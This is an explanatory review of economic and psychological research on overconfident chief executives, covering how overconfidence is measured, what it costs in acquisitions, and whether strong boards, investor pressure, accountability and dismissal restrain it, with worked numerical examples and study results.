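# Whether strong boards and monitoring curb overconfident chief executives

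## Overconfident chief executives and the people who can overrule them

An overconfident chief executive sincerely overestimates his or her own judgment or the value of the company's plans. Economists have linked this trait to heavy investment and especially to acquisitions, where one person's conviction can lead a company to spend billions of dollars on a single deal. Two groups can normally overrule the chief executive: the directors, who oversee the company's management, and the shareholders, who elect the directors. Whether they reduce the damage is an empirical question. It matters most at companies where they have lost this power, such as those whose founders hold special shares that outvote everyone else's. Some artificial intelligence developers have this share structure.

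### Honest error and self-dealing

Most rules for restraining managers are designed to address what economists call an agency problem, rather than overconfidence. An agency problem arises when a manager knowingly serves personal interests at the owners' expense, for instance by buying another company because running a larger business brings more pay and prestige. The textbook remedy is to tie the manager's wealth to the owners' through bonuses, shares and stock options, so that a manager who would lose money on a bad deal has a reason to avoid it.

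The remedy assumes that the manager knows the deal is bad. Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, dropped that assumption. When several companies bid for the same target, the winner tends to be the one that has overestimated its value most (the "winner's curse"). An executive who trusts the valuation too much makes no allowance for this and overpays in good faith. Paying the executive in shares then does little good and could do harm, because someone convinced that an acquisition will raise the share price has even more reason to go ahead. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, therefore concluded that standard incentive contracts were unlikely to correct an overconfident executive's decisions.

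J. B. Heaton's 2002 model of managerial optimism also did not assume that managers were disloyal. Looking back on that line of work in *Managerial optimism*, Heaton (2019) argued that optimism explains why managers both invest too much and prefer to spend the company's own cash before borrowing or issuing shares. Older theories needed incompatible assumptions about managers' loyalty to explain both habits. Optimistic managers overinvest because they overrate their projects, and they are reluctant to issue shares because they think the shares are underpriced.

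The 1994 takeover of the entertainment company Paramount suggests that a chief executive's large ownership stake may do little to prevent overpayment. Two companies, Viacom and QVC, were bidding, and one of them was nearly certain to win. This allowed Hietala, Kaplan and Robinson (2002), in *What is the Price of Hubris?*, to work out from share prices what Viacom would have been worth without the deal. They estimated that Viacom overpaid by more than $2 billion in a $9.2 billion purchase. Its chief executive, Sumner Redstone, owned over 75% of the company, so he bore roughly three quarters of that loss. Hietala and colleagues offered two explanations, which may both be true: Redstone valued Paramount far more highly than the market did, or he wanted it for reasons other than money. One deal is not enough to tell which is right. But Redstone plainly did not lack a financial incentive to avoid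 overpaying, and because he held more than three quarters of the votes, no other shareholder could have stopped the deal.

### Three ways to measure overconfidence

Nobody can observe an executive's beliefs directly, so researchers infer them from how executives handle their own money. They assume that an empire-builder who knows the company's acquisitions destroy value should reduce his or her personal stake in it as early as possible, while an overconfident one who believes in the acquisitions should keep it.

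The best-known measure of overconfidence uses stock options, which let an executive buy company shares at the price on the day of the grant, usually for up to ten years. Chief executives cannot sell these options or legally hedge them, and their salary, reputation and much of their wealth already depend on the same company. A cautious chief executive therefore exercises the options once the shares have risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident "Longholders" if they at least once kept an option until the year it expired, even though the share price was at least 40% above the purchase price at the start of that year. The exact threshold hardly matters, because the share price was 253% above the purchase price for the median option held this long. Procrastination or well-founded inside knowledge could also lead executives to hold their options. However,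 over two thirds of Longholders had made other trades in their personal portfolios during the previous two years, which counts against procrastination. They would also, on average, have done at least as well by exercising earlier and buying the broad market, which counts against inside knowledge.

Another measure of overconfidence uses press descriptions. For each chief executive, Malmendier and Tate compared the number of articles in five business publications that used words such as "confident" or "optimistic" with the number that used words such as "cautious", "frugal" or "steady". Some of the confidence may be salesmanship rather than belief, since in 55% of the "confident" articles the chief executive was the one expressing it. The press measure correlates only weakly with the option measure (0.1), though both predict more acquisitions.

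A third measure uses chief executives' purchases of their own company's shares. Kolasinski and Li (2011), in *Can strong boards and trading experience help CEOs make better decisions?*, classed a chief executive as overconfident in a given year if he or she bought the company's stock over the next two years and, on average, lost money relative to companies of similar size. This can misclassify unlucky chief executives as overconfident. But the option records covered fewer than 500 large companies and stopped in 1994, before the public databases on boards begin, so researchers could hardly have used them to test what boards do about overconfidence. Insider-trading records cover nearly every listed American company from 1986.

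In *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2021) tested how well the option measure captures a personality trait by comparing it with a consulting firm's assessments of candidates for senior jobs. Of the candidates, 67 later ran public companies, and nine of those were Longholders. The nine scored lower on general talent, listening and openness to criticism. Kaplan and colleagues still regard overconfidence as distinct from low ability, but nine people is a small sample, and some of what the option studies attribute to overconfidence may be lack of skill. If the finding on criticism holds up, overconfident chief executives will often ignore directors who only offer advice.

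In this literature, "overconfidence" also means false precision. Ben-David, Harvey and Graham (2007), in *Managerial Overconfidence and Corporate Policies*, collected executives' forecasts of stock market returns over ten years. The executives' ranges should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but did so only 36% of the time. This error concerns the market at large, so an executive could make it without overrating his or her own plans.

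### What overconfidence costs

*Who makes acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2008), the published version of the option study, provides the usual baseline. It found that the odds of an acquisition are 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. The study covered 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994 and counted only purchases worth at least 5% of the buyer's value. Longholders completed at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years (16%), compared with 343 of 3,249 (11%) for other chief executives.

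Investors also liked the Longholders' deals less. Over the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares fell by 0.90% relative to the market when a Longholder was in charge and by 0.12% otherwise. (One passage of the 2007 manuscript gives 0.27% for the comparison group, but 0.12% fits the 0.78-point difference reported there.) The gap widened to 1.12 points after controlling for deal type, payment method, board size and the chief executive's own stake. Longholders made up about a tenth of chief executives, yet their bids accounted for $2.15 billion of the $4.39 billion that buyers' shareholders lost around announcements.

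The extra loss averaged $7.7 million per bid, a modest sum for companies of this size. However, an average gives little information about the worst cases, and a three-day price change reflects what investors expected, which may differ from how the deal turned out. Malmendier and Tate acknowledge that overconfidence may encourage entrepreneurship or offset a manager's excessive caution, but they found no such benefit in mergers. They concluded by suggesting that independent directors might need to take "a more active role in project assessment and selection", though they had not tested this.

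### What directors and investors can do

In their review of the field, *Behavioral Corporate Finance* (2020), Guenzel and Malmendier conclude that selection in the job market, learning from experience and market discipline have not been enough to make managers behave rationally. The remaining safeguard against overconfident chief executives is monitoring, which means checking their decisions with some power to change, block or punish them.

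A board appoints and advises the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and can dismiss the chief executive. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must approve a merger before any legally required shareholder vote. These powers are not equally useful against a chief executive who is honestly mistaken. Advice helps only if the chief executive is willing to listen. The threat of dismissal for a failed deal should do little to deter someone who is sure the deal will succeed, though an actual dismissal does prevent the next one. Approval looks the most promising, because directors can refuse a deal without first persuading the person who proposed it.

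Directors who can overrule a chief executive may still not do so. A director who also reports to the chief executive is badly placed to vote against the boss. This is the argument for independent directors, who have no job at the company and no material business tie to it. American listed companies have had to appoint more of them since the Sarbanes-Oxley reform of 2002. Board size matters too. In *Can Strong Boards and Trading Their Own Firm's Stock Help CEOs Make Better Decisions?*, Kolasinski and Li (2013) define a strong board as one with four to twelve members, most of them independent, reasoning that independent directors have less influence on a larger board. One objection to independent directors is that they know the business less well than the chief executive they are judging, and see much of it through that person's reports. Researchers long neglected whether boards help managers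 make better decisions, as opposed to keeping them honest, and Kolasinski and Li observed that there was little evidence on it.

Investors influence a chief executive indirectly. They can vote against directors, and against deals that come to a vote. They can sell their shares, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive to pay for acquisitions in stock. They can sue, but American courts generally defer to decisions that a board made in good faith, which helps a chief executive who was mistaken rather than disloyal. They can also campaign publicly for a change of strategy or directors, as activist hedge funds do.

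Critics accuse those funds of sacrificing a company's future for a quick gain. Barzuza and Talley (2019), in *Long-Term Bias*, replied that managers are prone to the opposite mistake. Executives are especially likely to overrate long-term projects because evidence of failure arrives late and piecemeal, and they tend to discount it. Pressure from impatient investors can offset this bias, even if the investors are themselves short-sighted. The argument is plausible, but the two errors cancel out only if they are similar in size, and nothing guarantees that they will be.

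Dual-class shares weaken both the board and the other shareholders. These shares carry unequal votes, which lets a founder control a company while owning a minority of it. A founder with most of the votes chooses the directors, so even a board that meets the independence rules risks being replaced at the next election if it blocks the founder's plan. Other shareholders can still sell or sue, but they can no longer win a vote, so their campaigns put little pressure on the founder.

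### How to read the evidence

Studies in this field mostly report odds ratios and interaction effects. To illustrate both with an invented example, suppose researchers follow 240 companies for a year, 60 in each of four groups, and count how many make an acquisition.

| | Ordinary chief executive | Overconfident chief executive | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak board | 12 of 60 (odds 0.25) | 20 of 60 (odds 0.50) | 2.0 |
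| Strong board | 10 of 60 (odds 0.20) | 12 of 60 (odds 0.25) | 1.25 |

The odds are the number of companies that bought something divided by the number that did not. Among companies with weak boards, the odds are 20/40, or 0.5, with an overconfident chief executive and 12/48, or 0.25, with an ordinary one. Dividing 0.5 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 2, so overconfidence doubles the odds. The probability rises by less, from 20% to 33%. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

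Under a strong board, overconfidence multiplies the odds of an acquisition by only 1.25, compared with 2 under a weak board. The interaction effect is the first ratio divided by the second, or 0.625. Strong boards in this example also go with slightly fewer acquisitions by ordinary chief executives (10, down from 12), but that difference is not part of the interaction effect. Most studies of boards and overconfidence test for this interaction, meaning whether overconfidence does less harm when the board is strong. Malmendier and Tate found that boards of up to twelve members went with fewer acquisitions at companies with plenty of cash, but that result doesn't show whether small boards restrain overconfident executives more than other executives.

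Companies do not get their boards at random. Those with independent directors may be older or in slower industries, and may make fewer acquisitions for that reason alone. It is therefore better to test whether strong boards weaken the effect of overconfidence on acquisitions than whether companies with strong boards make fewer of them. Kolasinski and Li point out that a hidden difference between companies could distort this test only if it weakened the effect of overconfidence itself, and they knew of no theory that predicted such a difference. But if companies with strong boards also happened to have stricter lenders, for example, the lenders could be the ones restraining overconfident chief executives.

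It is also hard to establish whether overconfidence has a larger effect at some companies than at others. In Malmendier and Tate's data, overconfidence raised the odds of an acquisition by a factor of 1.97 at cash-rich companies and 1.55 at the rest. Each figure was significantly different from 1, but the two were not significantly different from each other, so the data could not show that cash changed the effect. Studies that compare strong boards with weak ones face the same difficulty. The returns on the deals that go ahead also matter as much as their number, because a board that refused every proposal would look effective if judged only by how few acquisitions the company made.

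## What economic models and laboratory experiments predict

Models and experiments avoid the problem that companies do not get their boards at random. Economists choose a model's assumptions and work out what follows, while psychologists randomly assign people to experimental conditions, but both methods leave out much of corporate life.

### Why boards promote overconfident managers

Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, modeled a board that cares only about the company's value and still tends to appoint overconfident chief executives. In their model, overconfident managers trust their own information too much and therefore underestimate risk, which differs from the inflated valuations in Roll's account of takeovers.

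The model begins with several managers competing for the top job. The board cannot see how able each one is, so it promotes the manager whose projects have had the best results, since good results are on average a sign of ability. Each manager chooses how much risk to take. Because only the best record wins, a gamble is worth more to a candidate than its average result suggests, but most managers dislike risk and hold back. Overconfident managers see less risk in the same projects, so they gamble more.

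Suppose, for example, that five equally able managers compete to become chief executive. Four run safe projects that earn either 8 or 12 with equal chances, and the fifth, who is overconfident, runs a risky project that earns either 0 or 20 with equal chances. All five projects earn 10 on average, but the fifth manager has the best result half the time, while each of the others has it one time in eight. Even a careful board cannot see the risks behind the results, so repeated contests of this kind will fill chief executives' jobs with people who are more overconfident than the managers they beat.

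A value-maximizing board may be content with that, up to a point. Chief executives have much of their wealth tied to one company, so they tend to reject risky projects that shareholders, who can diversify, would like them to accept. Overconfidence makes chief executives more willing to accept these projects. Suppose a project gains 30 if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails. Shareholders should want it whenever the chance of success is above 40%. A cautious chief executive who minds losses twice as much as gains will want it only above 57%, and will turn down good projects in between. If the chief executive also overestimates every chance of success by 17 percentage points, the two errors cancel out. With an overestimate of 30 points, the chief executive will accept projects whose true chance of success is as low as 27%, and those below 40% lose money on average.

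This example treats overconfidence only as overestimating the chance of success, but it reproduces Goel and Thakor's main result, that the company's value first rises and then falls as a risk-averse chief executive becomes more overconfident. It also shows why overconfidence differs from a greater tolerance for risk. A chief executive who gave losses and gains equal weight would stop at 40%, as shareholders want, but an overconfident one has no reason to stop there. Goel and Thakor also found that overconfident chief executives spend too little on gathering information, because they believe they already know enough.

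The board in the model dismisses very diffident and very overconfident chief executives but keeps moderately overconfident ones. Very diffident chief executives turn down too many good projects and very overconfident ones accept too many bad ones, so the company can expect to do better with a replacement. Whether real boards behave this way has to be tested with data. They may find it difficult, because a lucky, overconfident chief executive looks much like a skilled one.

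This account only partly fits a founder who controls the votes. Most startups fail, so successful founders have arguably survived a harsher contest than any corporate promotion, and many of them probably took large risks. The boldness that helped them survive may still be valuable, which is part of the case for founder control. But if it becomes excessive, the board cannot limit the damage by dismissing them.

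### How monitoring can cost a board information

In Goel and Thakor's model, the board learns about the chief executive from the company's results. Real directors also depend on what the chief executive tells them, and a chief executive may tell a strict board less. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, modelled a board that both advises and monitors. A chief executive who shares more information gets better advice, but also gives the board a better basis for interfering. An independent board monitors more strictly, so the chief executive may share less with it. Adams and Ferreira concluded that shareholders can sometimes be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

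The chief executive in their model withholds information to stay in control. An honest but overconfident one might do the same for the company's sake, fearing that directors would misread a temporary setback and block a good plan. Overconfidence could also make a chief executive more open, because someone who is sure the facts support the plan has little reason to hide them. Even a friendly board will lack some information. Overconfident chief executives may leave out contrary evidence because they think it unimportant or, as in Goel and Thakor's model, may never have collected it.

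### When a veto is worth having

A simple example shows how much information a board needs for its veto to help. Suppose half of all proposed projects are worth +20 to the company and half are worth −10, and the chief executive wants to pursue them all. Without a veto, the average project is worth +5.

Now give the board a veto, and suppose it judges each project correctly with probability *q*. It approves a good project with probability *q* and a bad one with probability 1 − *q*, so the average value per proposal is

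½ × *q* × 20 − ½ × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 15*q* − 5.

This is more than +5 only if *q* is above two thirds. The threshold is higher than one half because rejecting a good project costs 20, while approving a bad one costs only 10. Compared with having no veto, a board that is right 80% of the time raises the shareholders' average from +5 to +7, while one that is right 60% of the time lowers it to +4.

Adams and Ferreira's argument implies that *q*, the board's accuracy, might fall when a board becomes stricter, because the chief executive starts withholding information. Suppose a board would be right 80% of the time if it knew everything the chief executive knows, but only 60% of the time once information is withheld. The strict board would then go from adding 2 per proposal to subtracting 1. With a friendlier board that still hears everything but acts on only half of its objections, the average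 payoff would be 6 per proposal. If strictness reduced accuracy only to 75%, the strict board's average payoff would be 6.25, which is slightly better. Theory alone cannot settle which kind of board is better, because the answer depends on how much information a board loses by being strict.

A board that knew it was right only 60% of the time could avoid the loss by approving every project. A project it disliked would still have a 40% chance of being good, so the expected gain from approving it (40% of 20, or 8) would exceed the expected loss (60% of 10, or 6). The harm therefore comes from directors who trust their own judgment without realizing how much information they have not heard.

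The example so far assumes that half the proposals are good. An overconfident chief executive will probably propose a larger share of bad projects, which makes a veto more useful. The table adds a case in which only a third of proposals are good.

| Average value per proposal | Half are good | A third are good |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | +5 | 0 |
| Board right 80% of the time | +7 | +4 |
| Board right 60% of the time | +4 | +1.3 |

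When a third of proposals are good, a veto helps as long as the board is right more than half the time. The same poorly informed board therefore helps a company with a seriously overconfident chief executive, although it harmed one with sound proposals. This is a theoretical reason to expect the interaction effect that company studies look for.

In the same example, data on completed deals could be misleading. If half the proposals are good and the board is right 60% of the time, the projects that go ahead are worth +8 on average, compared with +5 when there is no veto. A researcher who saw only those projects would conclude that the board had improved results, even though shareholders lost the gains from the good projects it rejected.

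### Experiments on accountability

Besides blocking bad projects, a board might make the chief executive think harder before proposing them. Psychologists study this effect as accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's views to others.

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 more. Some participants gave their predictions anonymously. Others learned, either before or after seeing the first set of answers, that they would have to justify their predictions. Those who learned beforehand formed more complex impressions, made more accurate predictions and had more realistic confidence in them than the other two groups. Learning afterward did not bring these benefits.

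This is some of the most direct laboratory evidence that answering to others can reduce overconfidence. It also suggests that timing is crucial. People who expect questions while they are still undecided can look for weaknesses in their thinking, but once they have reached a conclusion, they are more likely to look for ways to defend it.

The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), describes an experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996). People who had to explain how they reached their judgments (process accountability) gave better-calibrated probabilities than people who answered only for the accuracy of their judgments (outcome accountability). Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, events called 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and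 Yates suggested that answering for results alone adds stress, which makes thinking more rigid, and gives people no guidance on how to improve. In another experiment in the review, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that process accountability made people less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action.

Shares and bonuses are a form of outcome accountability, so these results fit the argument that incentive pay does little to correct an executive who is honestly mistaken. The results also imply that directors should question how a chief executive arrived at a valuation, and do so before they know whether the deal has worked.

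Patil and colleagues nevertheless doubted that the advantage of process accountability would carry over to organizations. Participants who had to explain their process usually expected an interview, which may have made them feel that someone valued their views. Those who answered for outcomes often had no interview and only received a bonus for good results, as Patil and colleagues said was the case in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's experiment. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from being treated with respect. The participants also did not know which methods their evaluators favored, so they had to think broadly. Managers usually do know, and can satisfy a board by following the accepted routine. For example, a chief executive who has already decided to buy a company can still commission the customary consultant's report to satisfy the board.

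De Langhe and colleagues (2011) found that outcome accountability reduced performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that called for more holistic judgment. Deciding whether two companies would be worth more together may well be a holistic task.

More careful thought does not always produce better judgment. In Tetlock and Boettger (1989), *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, 160 undergraduates predicted either a student's grades or the likelihood that a therapy patient was a child abuser. Some of those predicting grades knew only that the student studied 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also received irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis. Useless details tend to make people's predictions less extreme, and accountability made this error worse. Accountable participants also responded more strongly to additional information that was relevant,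 so they were not simply being cautious. They used more of the information they were given but were no better at telling which of it mattered. This is a reason for a board to ask a chief executive for the few facts on which a deal depends and to be wary of long presentations.

### How boards compare with the best conditions in the laboratory

Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences people's decisions, but not always for the better. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed when it helps. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is reasonably well informed, cares about accuracy, is interested in how people reach their judgments, and has a legitimate reason to ask. People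 who know what the audience thinks tend to drift toward its view, and those who have already committed themselves to a position tend to defend it.

A typical board of independent directors meets some of these conditions. It has a clear right to ask questions, and chief executives always know that they will need its approval. But it often asks its questions too late, because directors may not discuss an acquisition in detail until management has chosen the target and negotiated a price. McDonald and Khanna (2013), in *When Will They Learn?*, a working paper that applies the accountability research to boards, argued that questions at such a late stage encourage chief executives to defend their plans. A board could help by discussing the alternatives before management chooses one.

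Independent directors may also have too little expertise, and a chief executive who does not respect their knowledge has less reason to prepare for their objections. McDonald and Khanna cited a 2008 survey study they had conducted with James Westphal, which found that board monitoring was less likely to lead chief executives to seek advice beyond their close contacts when the directors had little experience as top managers. The chief executive may also know the directors' views in advance, since someone who has worked with the same people for years can often predict their reactions, or ask them privately before the meeting.

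A board picked by a controlling founder is likely to do worse on this last condition, because founders can choose directors who share their outlook. McDonald and Khanna described an exploratory analysis in one of Tetlock's early experiments (1983), in which some participants had to justify their opinions on social issues. Having to do so made them more self-critical only if they expected an audience with different politics from their own, and not if they expected a like-minded one.

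In other respects a founder's board could do better than average. A founder can recruit directors with deep technical knowledge, whose objections would be hard to dismiss. McDonald and Khanna also argued that chief executives are more willing to admit doubts to directors they trust, and founders presumably trust the people they choose. Adams and Ferreira made a similar case for friendly boards.

Participants in these experiments thought harder because they expected to explain themselves, and the audience did not need a veto to have this effect. Directors whom a founder can outvote might therefore still improve the founder's decisions, provided the founder cares what they think and cannot predict their views. An overconfident founder may be unlikely to meet these conditions, given what Kaplan and colleagues found about openness to criticism.

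### Assigned dissent and simulated boards

A board whose members tend to agree can assign someone to disagree. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) tested this with MBA students who worked in groups on a business strategy case. Some groups talked until they reached a consensus. Others used devil's advocacy, in which some members attacked the proposal of the rest, or dialectical inquiry, in which some members built a rival proposal on opposing assumptions. Both forms of organized conflict produced better recommendations than consensus did. They also brought better assumptions to light, and dialectical inquiry did this best. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with managers and again found an advantage for organized conflict.

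Role-played disagreement may be less effective than real disagreement. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared devil's advocates with people who held the minority view, and found that the real dissenters prompted more original thinking in the rest of the group. A founder who asks a loyal director to argue the other side may therefore gain less than one who appoints a director likely to disagree. The students' dissatisfaction also suggests why founders might avoid both kinds of dissent. A director who annoys a controlling founder can lose their board seat, a much greater risk than dissenters face in a laboratory.

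In *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior* (Gillette, Noe and Rebello, 2003), participants acted as board members voting on projects. Insiders knew how good a project was but could profit from a decision that hurt the institution. Outsiders lacked this information but shared the institution's interests. Boards that included outsiders made the best decision for the institution in the vast majority of cases, even when insiders faced no penalty for giving conflicting recommendations.

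*Board Structures Around the World* (2008), by the same researchers, compared several kinds of board. Single boards controlled by outsiders chose the institution's preferred policy most often. Two-tier boards, which separate the supervisors from the managers, chose it more often than boards controlled by insiders. But two-tier boards were too conservative and often rejected good projects, the same mistake that makes a poorly informed veto harmful in the example above.

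These results are more encouraging about controlling dishonest insiders than overconfident ones. Outsiders who know nothing about a project can still oversee it well if the insiders know the truth and only need a reason to reveal it. But an overconfident chief executive may reveal everything he or she believes and still be wrong. The board then needs its own information, or at least another insider who sees the project differently and is willing to say so.

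### What students can show about directors

Most of these experiments used students, and the stakes were small. Tetlock and Boettger's participants received course credit or $4. Random assignment to conditions makes the results good evidence that details such as the timing of questions can change how people think, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the effects would be in a boardroom.

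If Goel and Thakor are right, companies select chief executives partly for overconfidence, so an average student's response to questioning may be a poor guide to theirs. Chief executives may also have spent years on a plan and announced it publicly, and that kind of commitment makes accountability backfire.

In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment published in the journal *Marketing Science*, account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a mock meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A chief executive could likewise learn to present a plan in terms the directors like. A chapter on intelligence analysts, published by the National Academies, distinguishes between changing what people say they think and changing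 how they think. A board that hears a more cautious presentation cannot easily tell whether the chief executive's thinking has changed or only the Presentation.

The accountability experiments also do not show how much a veto adds to having to explain oneself, because their audiences could not overrule anyone. Gillette and colleagues gave outsiders a vote, but their insiders knew the truth. An experiment closer to the problem would give some participants a plan they sincerely overrate and vary whether the people questioning them could also stop it.

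## Company data on boards, acquisitions and dismissals

Company records can show whether directors who have power over a chief executive use it, which the laboratory experiments did not test. Hayward and Hambrick (1997) examined the premiums paid in 106 large acquisitions, meaning the amount each buyer paid above the target's market price. They looked for signs of hubris, their term for exaggerated self-confidence, in the buyer's recent performance, recent media praise for its chief executive, and the chief executive's self-importance, measured by his or her pay relative to that of the next-best-paid executive. Each sign was associated with higher premiums, as was an index combining all three.

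The link between signs of hubris and the premium paid was stronger where the board was less vigilant, either because many directors were company insiders or the chief executive also chaired the board. Buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and they lost more when hubris and premiums were higher. These losses count against the explanation that successful chief executives pay more because they can do more with what they buy. But good results and flattering press also tend to give a company the cash and high share price it needs to overpay, so the indicators may partly reflect the means to overpay rather than the chief executive's overconfidence. Because every company in the sample was making an acquisition, Hayward and Hambrick could not tell whether vigilant boards had prevented any.

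### Strong boards and the number of deals

Kolasinski and Li studied how many acquisitions companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of listed American companies, made from 1996 to 2006. Their sample covered 15,204 company-years. By their share-purchase measure, the chief executive was overconfident in 7.6% of these. Companies had a strong board (four to twelve members, most of them independent) in 73.5%. The figures below come from the 2011 draft. The main conclusions are the same in the abstract of the version published in 2013.

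Overconfidence multiplied the odds of an acquisition in a given year by 1.5 at companies without a strong board and by 1.11 at companies with one. For a company with the sample's average chance of making an acquisition (27%), an overconfident chief executive would raise that chance to 36% under a weak board and 29% under a strong one. The difference between the two odds ratios narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

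Strong boards made a clearer difference to diversifying acquisitions, in which the buyer enters another industry. Malmendier and Tate had found that overconfidence had its largest effect on these deals. In Kolasinski and Li's data, overconfidence multiplied the odds of a diversifying acquisition by 2.24 at companies without a strong board and by 1.49 at companies with one, a difference significant at the 5% level.

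These ratios compare overconfident chief executives with ordinary ones who have the same kind of board. Kolasinski and Li's coefficients can also be used to compare all four combinations with a single baseline, an ordinary chief executive with a weak board:

| Odds relative to the baseline | Any acquisition | Diversifying acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Weak board, ordinary chief executive | 1 | 1 |
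| Weak board, overconfident chief executive | 1.50 | 2.24 |
| Strong board, ordinary chief executive | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Strong board, overconfident chief executive | 1.16 | 1.89 |

For acquisitions in general, the table fits the idea that strong boards restrain overconfident chief executives. Their odds of making a deal were about 23% lower under a strong board than under a weak one (1.16 against 1.50), while ordinary chief executives behaved much the same under both. For diversifying deals, more than half of the interaction effect comes from ordinary chief executives, whose odds were 26% higher under strong boards. The odds for overconfident ones were only about 16% lower (1.89 against 2.24). Companies with strong boards may have had other reasons to diversify, in which case the interaction is still a fairer test than the change among overconfident chief executives alone, but it does not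 directly measure how many deals directors stopped.

The estimates are also imprecise. Only about 1,150 company-years had an overconfident chief executive, and if weak boards were as common among these as elsewhere, only about 300 also had a weak board. For acquisitions in general, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of strong boards ranges from almost halving the odds ratio to leaving it unchanged.

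### What strong boards did not do

When Kolasinski and Li dropped the limit on board size and compared boards only by whether outsiders had a majority, overconfidence multiplied the odds of an acquisition by about 1.47 without such a majority and 1.15 with one. This is close to the main result, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.18). Outsiders had a majority in 82% of company-years, which left few other boards for comparison. The data therefore show neither that independence is useless nor that adding independent directors to a large board will restrain its chief executive.

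Earlier researchers had argued that large boards give better advice because they have more kinds of expertise. Kolasinski and Li set a size limit because they were interested in boards that intervene. On this view, a company that wants its board to overrule a chief executive may need a different board from one that mainly wants advice.

Having a separate chair made no detectable difference to the number of deals that overconfident chief executives made, although Hayward and Hambrick had found that it affected the premiums they paid. Takeover defenses and a large outside shareholder made no detectable difference either, and controlling for them barely changed the estimated effect of a strong board.

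Chief executives whose confidence proved justified, meaning those who bought their company's shares and did at least as well as the comparison companies, also made more acquisitions than ordinary ones. Strong boards did not reduce that number, which Kolasinski and Li took as a sign that directors can tell good judgment from bad. If so, strong boards avoid the main drawback of a veto, which is the loss of good projects. But directors cannot know whether a future share purchase will make money, and some executives end up in the "justified" group through luck. The result would be more convincing if strong boards had also improved the quality of the deals that went ahead.

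In the companies with board data, the buyer's shares did about 1.5 percentage points worse over the five days around the announcement when the chief executive was overconfident. Kolasinski and Li tested whether strong boards reduced this gap and found no evidence that they did. Kind and Twardawski (2016), in *Board Overconfidence in Mergers & Acquisitions*, credit Kolasinski and Li's published paper with showing that independent boards of the right size achieve better announcement returns. But its 2011 draft found no such improvement for overconfident chief executives' deals, and the published abstract does not claim one.

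Kolasinski and Li replied that making fewer deals still helps if the typical deal loses money. That is plausible for this sample, in which the average acquisition barely moved the buyer's share price, so a deal 1.5 points worse than the others would usually lose value. Even directors who could not tell good proposals from bad ones would then help shareholders by blocking some of them. The argument is weaker for smaller companies. In the full sample of 25,514 deals, buyers gained about 1% on average and overconfidence reduced the return by only 0.4 points, so blocking deals indiscriminately at smaller companies could have cost shareholders money.

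Another problem is that Kolasinski and Li identify overconfidence by what happens to an executive's share purchases after the year in question. If a company makes a bad acquisition and its shares then decline for some time, a chief executive who buys on the way down will lose money and count as overconfident for the year of the deal. Some of the link between overconfidence and acquisitions could therefore run backward, from bad deals to losing trades. Kolasinski and Li controlled for later share returns when they studied the quality of deals, but not the number. If this problem is serious, the interaction may partly reflect that companies with strong boards make fewer acquisitions that disappoint later, which is a benefit but not evidence that directors restrained an overconfident chief executive.

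### The effect of a personal loss

Losing their own money seemed to change chief executives more than a strong board did. In Kolasinski and Li's broadest sample, of 93,908 company-years, the odds of a diversifying acquisition were 2.1 times as high as usual in the two years before a chief executive's losing share purchase and about 60% lower than usual in the two years after it. The later deals also did no worse than other companies' deals when announced.

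Other explanations are possible. A company that has just entered a new industry may need time to absorb what it bought, and a fall in its share price makes further acquisitions harder. Kolasinski and Li controlled for recent acquisitions and the previous year's share performance, which partly addresses these explanations. They also found no similar drop among chief executives whose share purchases had made money. Both groups had increased their holdings, so this is evidence against the idea that owning more shares made the executives more careful.

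This finding qualifies the earlier argument that financial incentives do little to correct honest mistakes, because an executive may learn from an actual loss even if the prospect of one taught them nothing. Kolasinski and Li concluded that executives can overcome overconfidence if they feel its consequences directly, clearly and soon. Acquisitions rarely provide such feedback, because the results can take years to emerge and can usually be blamed on other things. Founders of private companies may have even less chance to learn this way, because their shares seldom trade and have no daily market price.

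Owning a large stake did not seem to restrain overconfident chief executives before a deal. The link between overconfidence and acquisitions was stronger among chief executives who had more of their wealth invested in the company. Kolasinski and Li took this as support for their measure, since someone already heavily exposed to a company must think very highly of it to buy more shares. The finding also fits the case of Viacom, whose chief executive bore most of the loss from overpaying for Paramount.

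### Dismissing and appointing chief executives

Boards can replace chief executives whose decisions they cannot improve. *CEO Optimism and Forced Turnover* (Campbell and co-authors, 2011) found that companies were more likely to force out very optimistic and very pessimistic chief executives than moderately optimistic ones, as Goel and Thakor's model predicted. According to Kolasinski and Li, an earlier version of the study also found that overconfident chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs when the board was independent.

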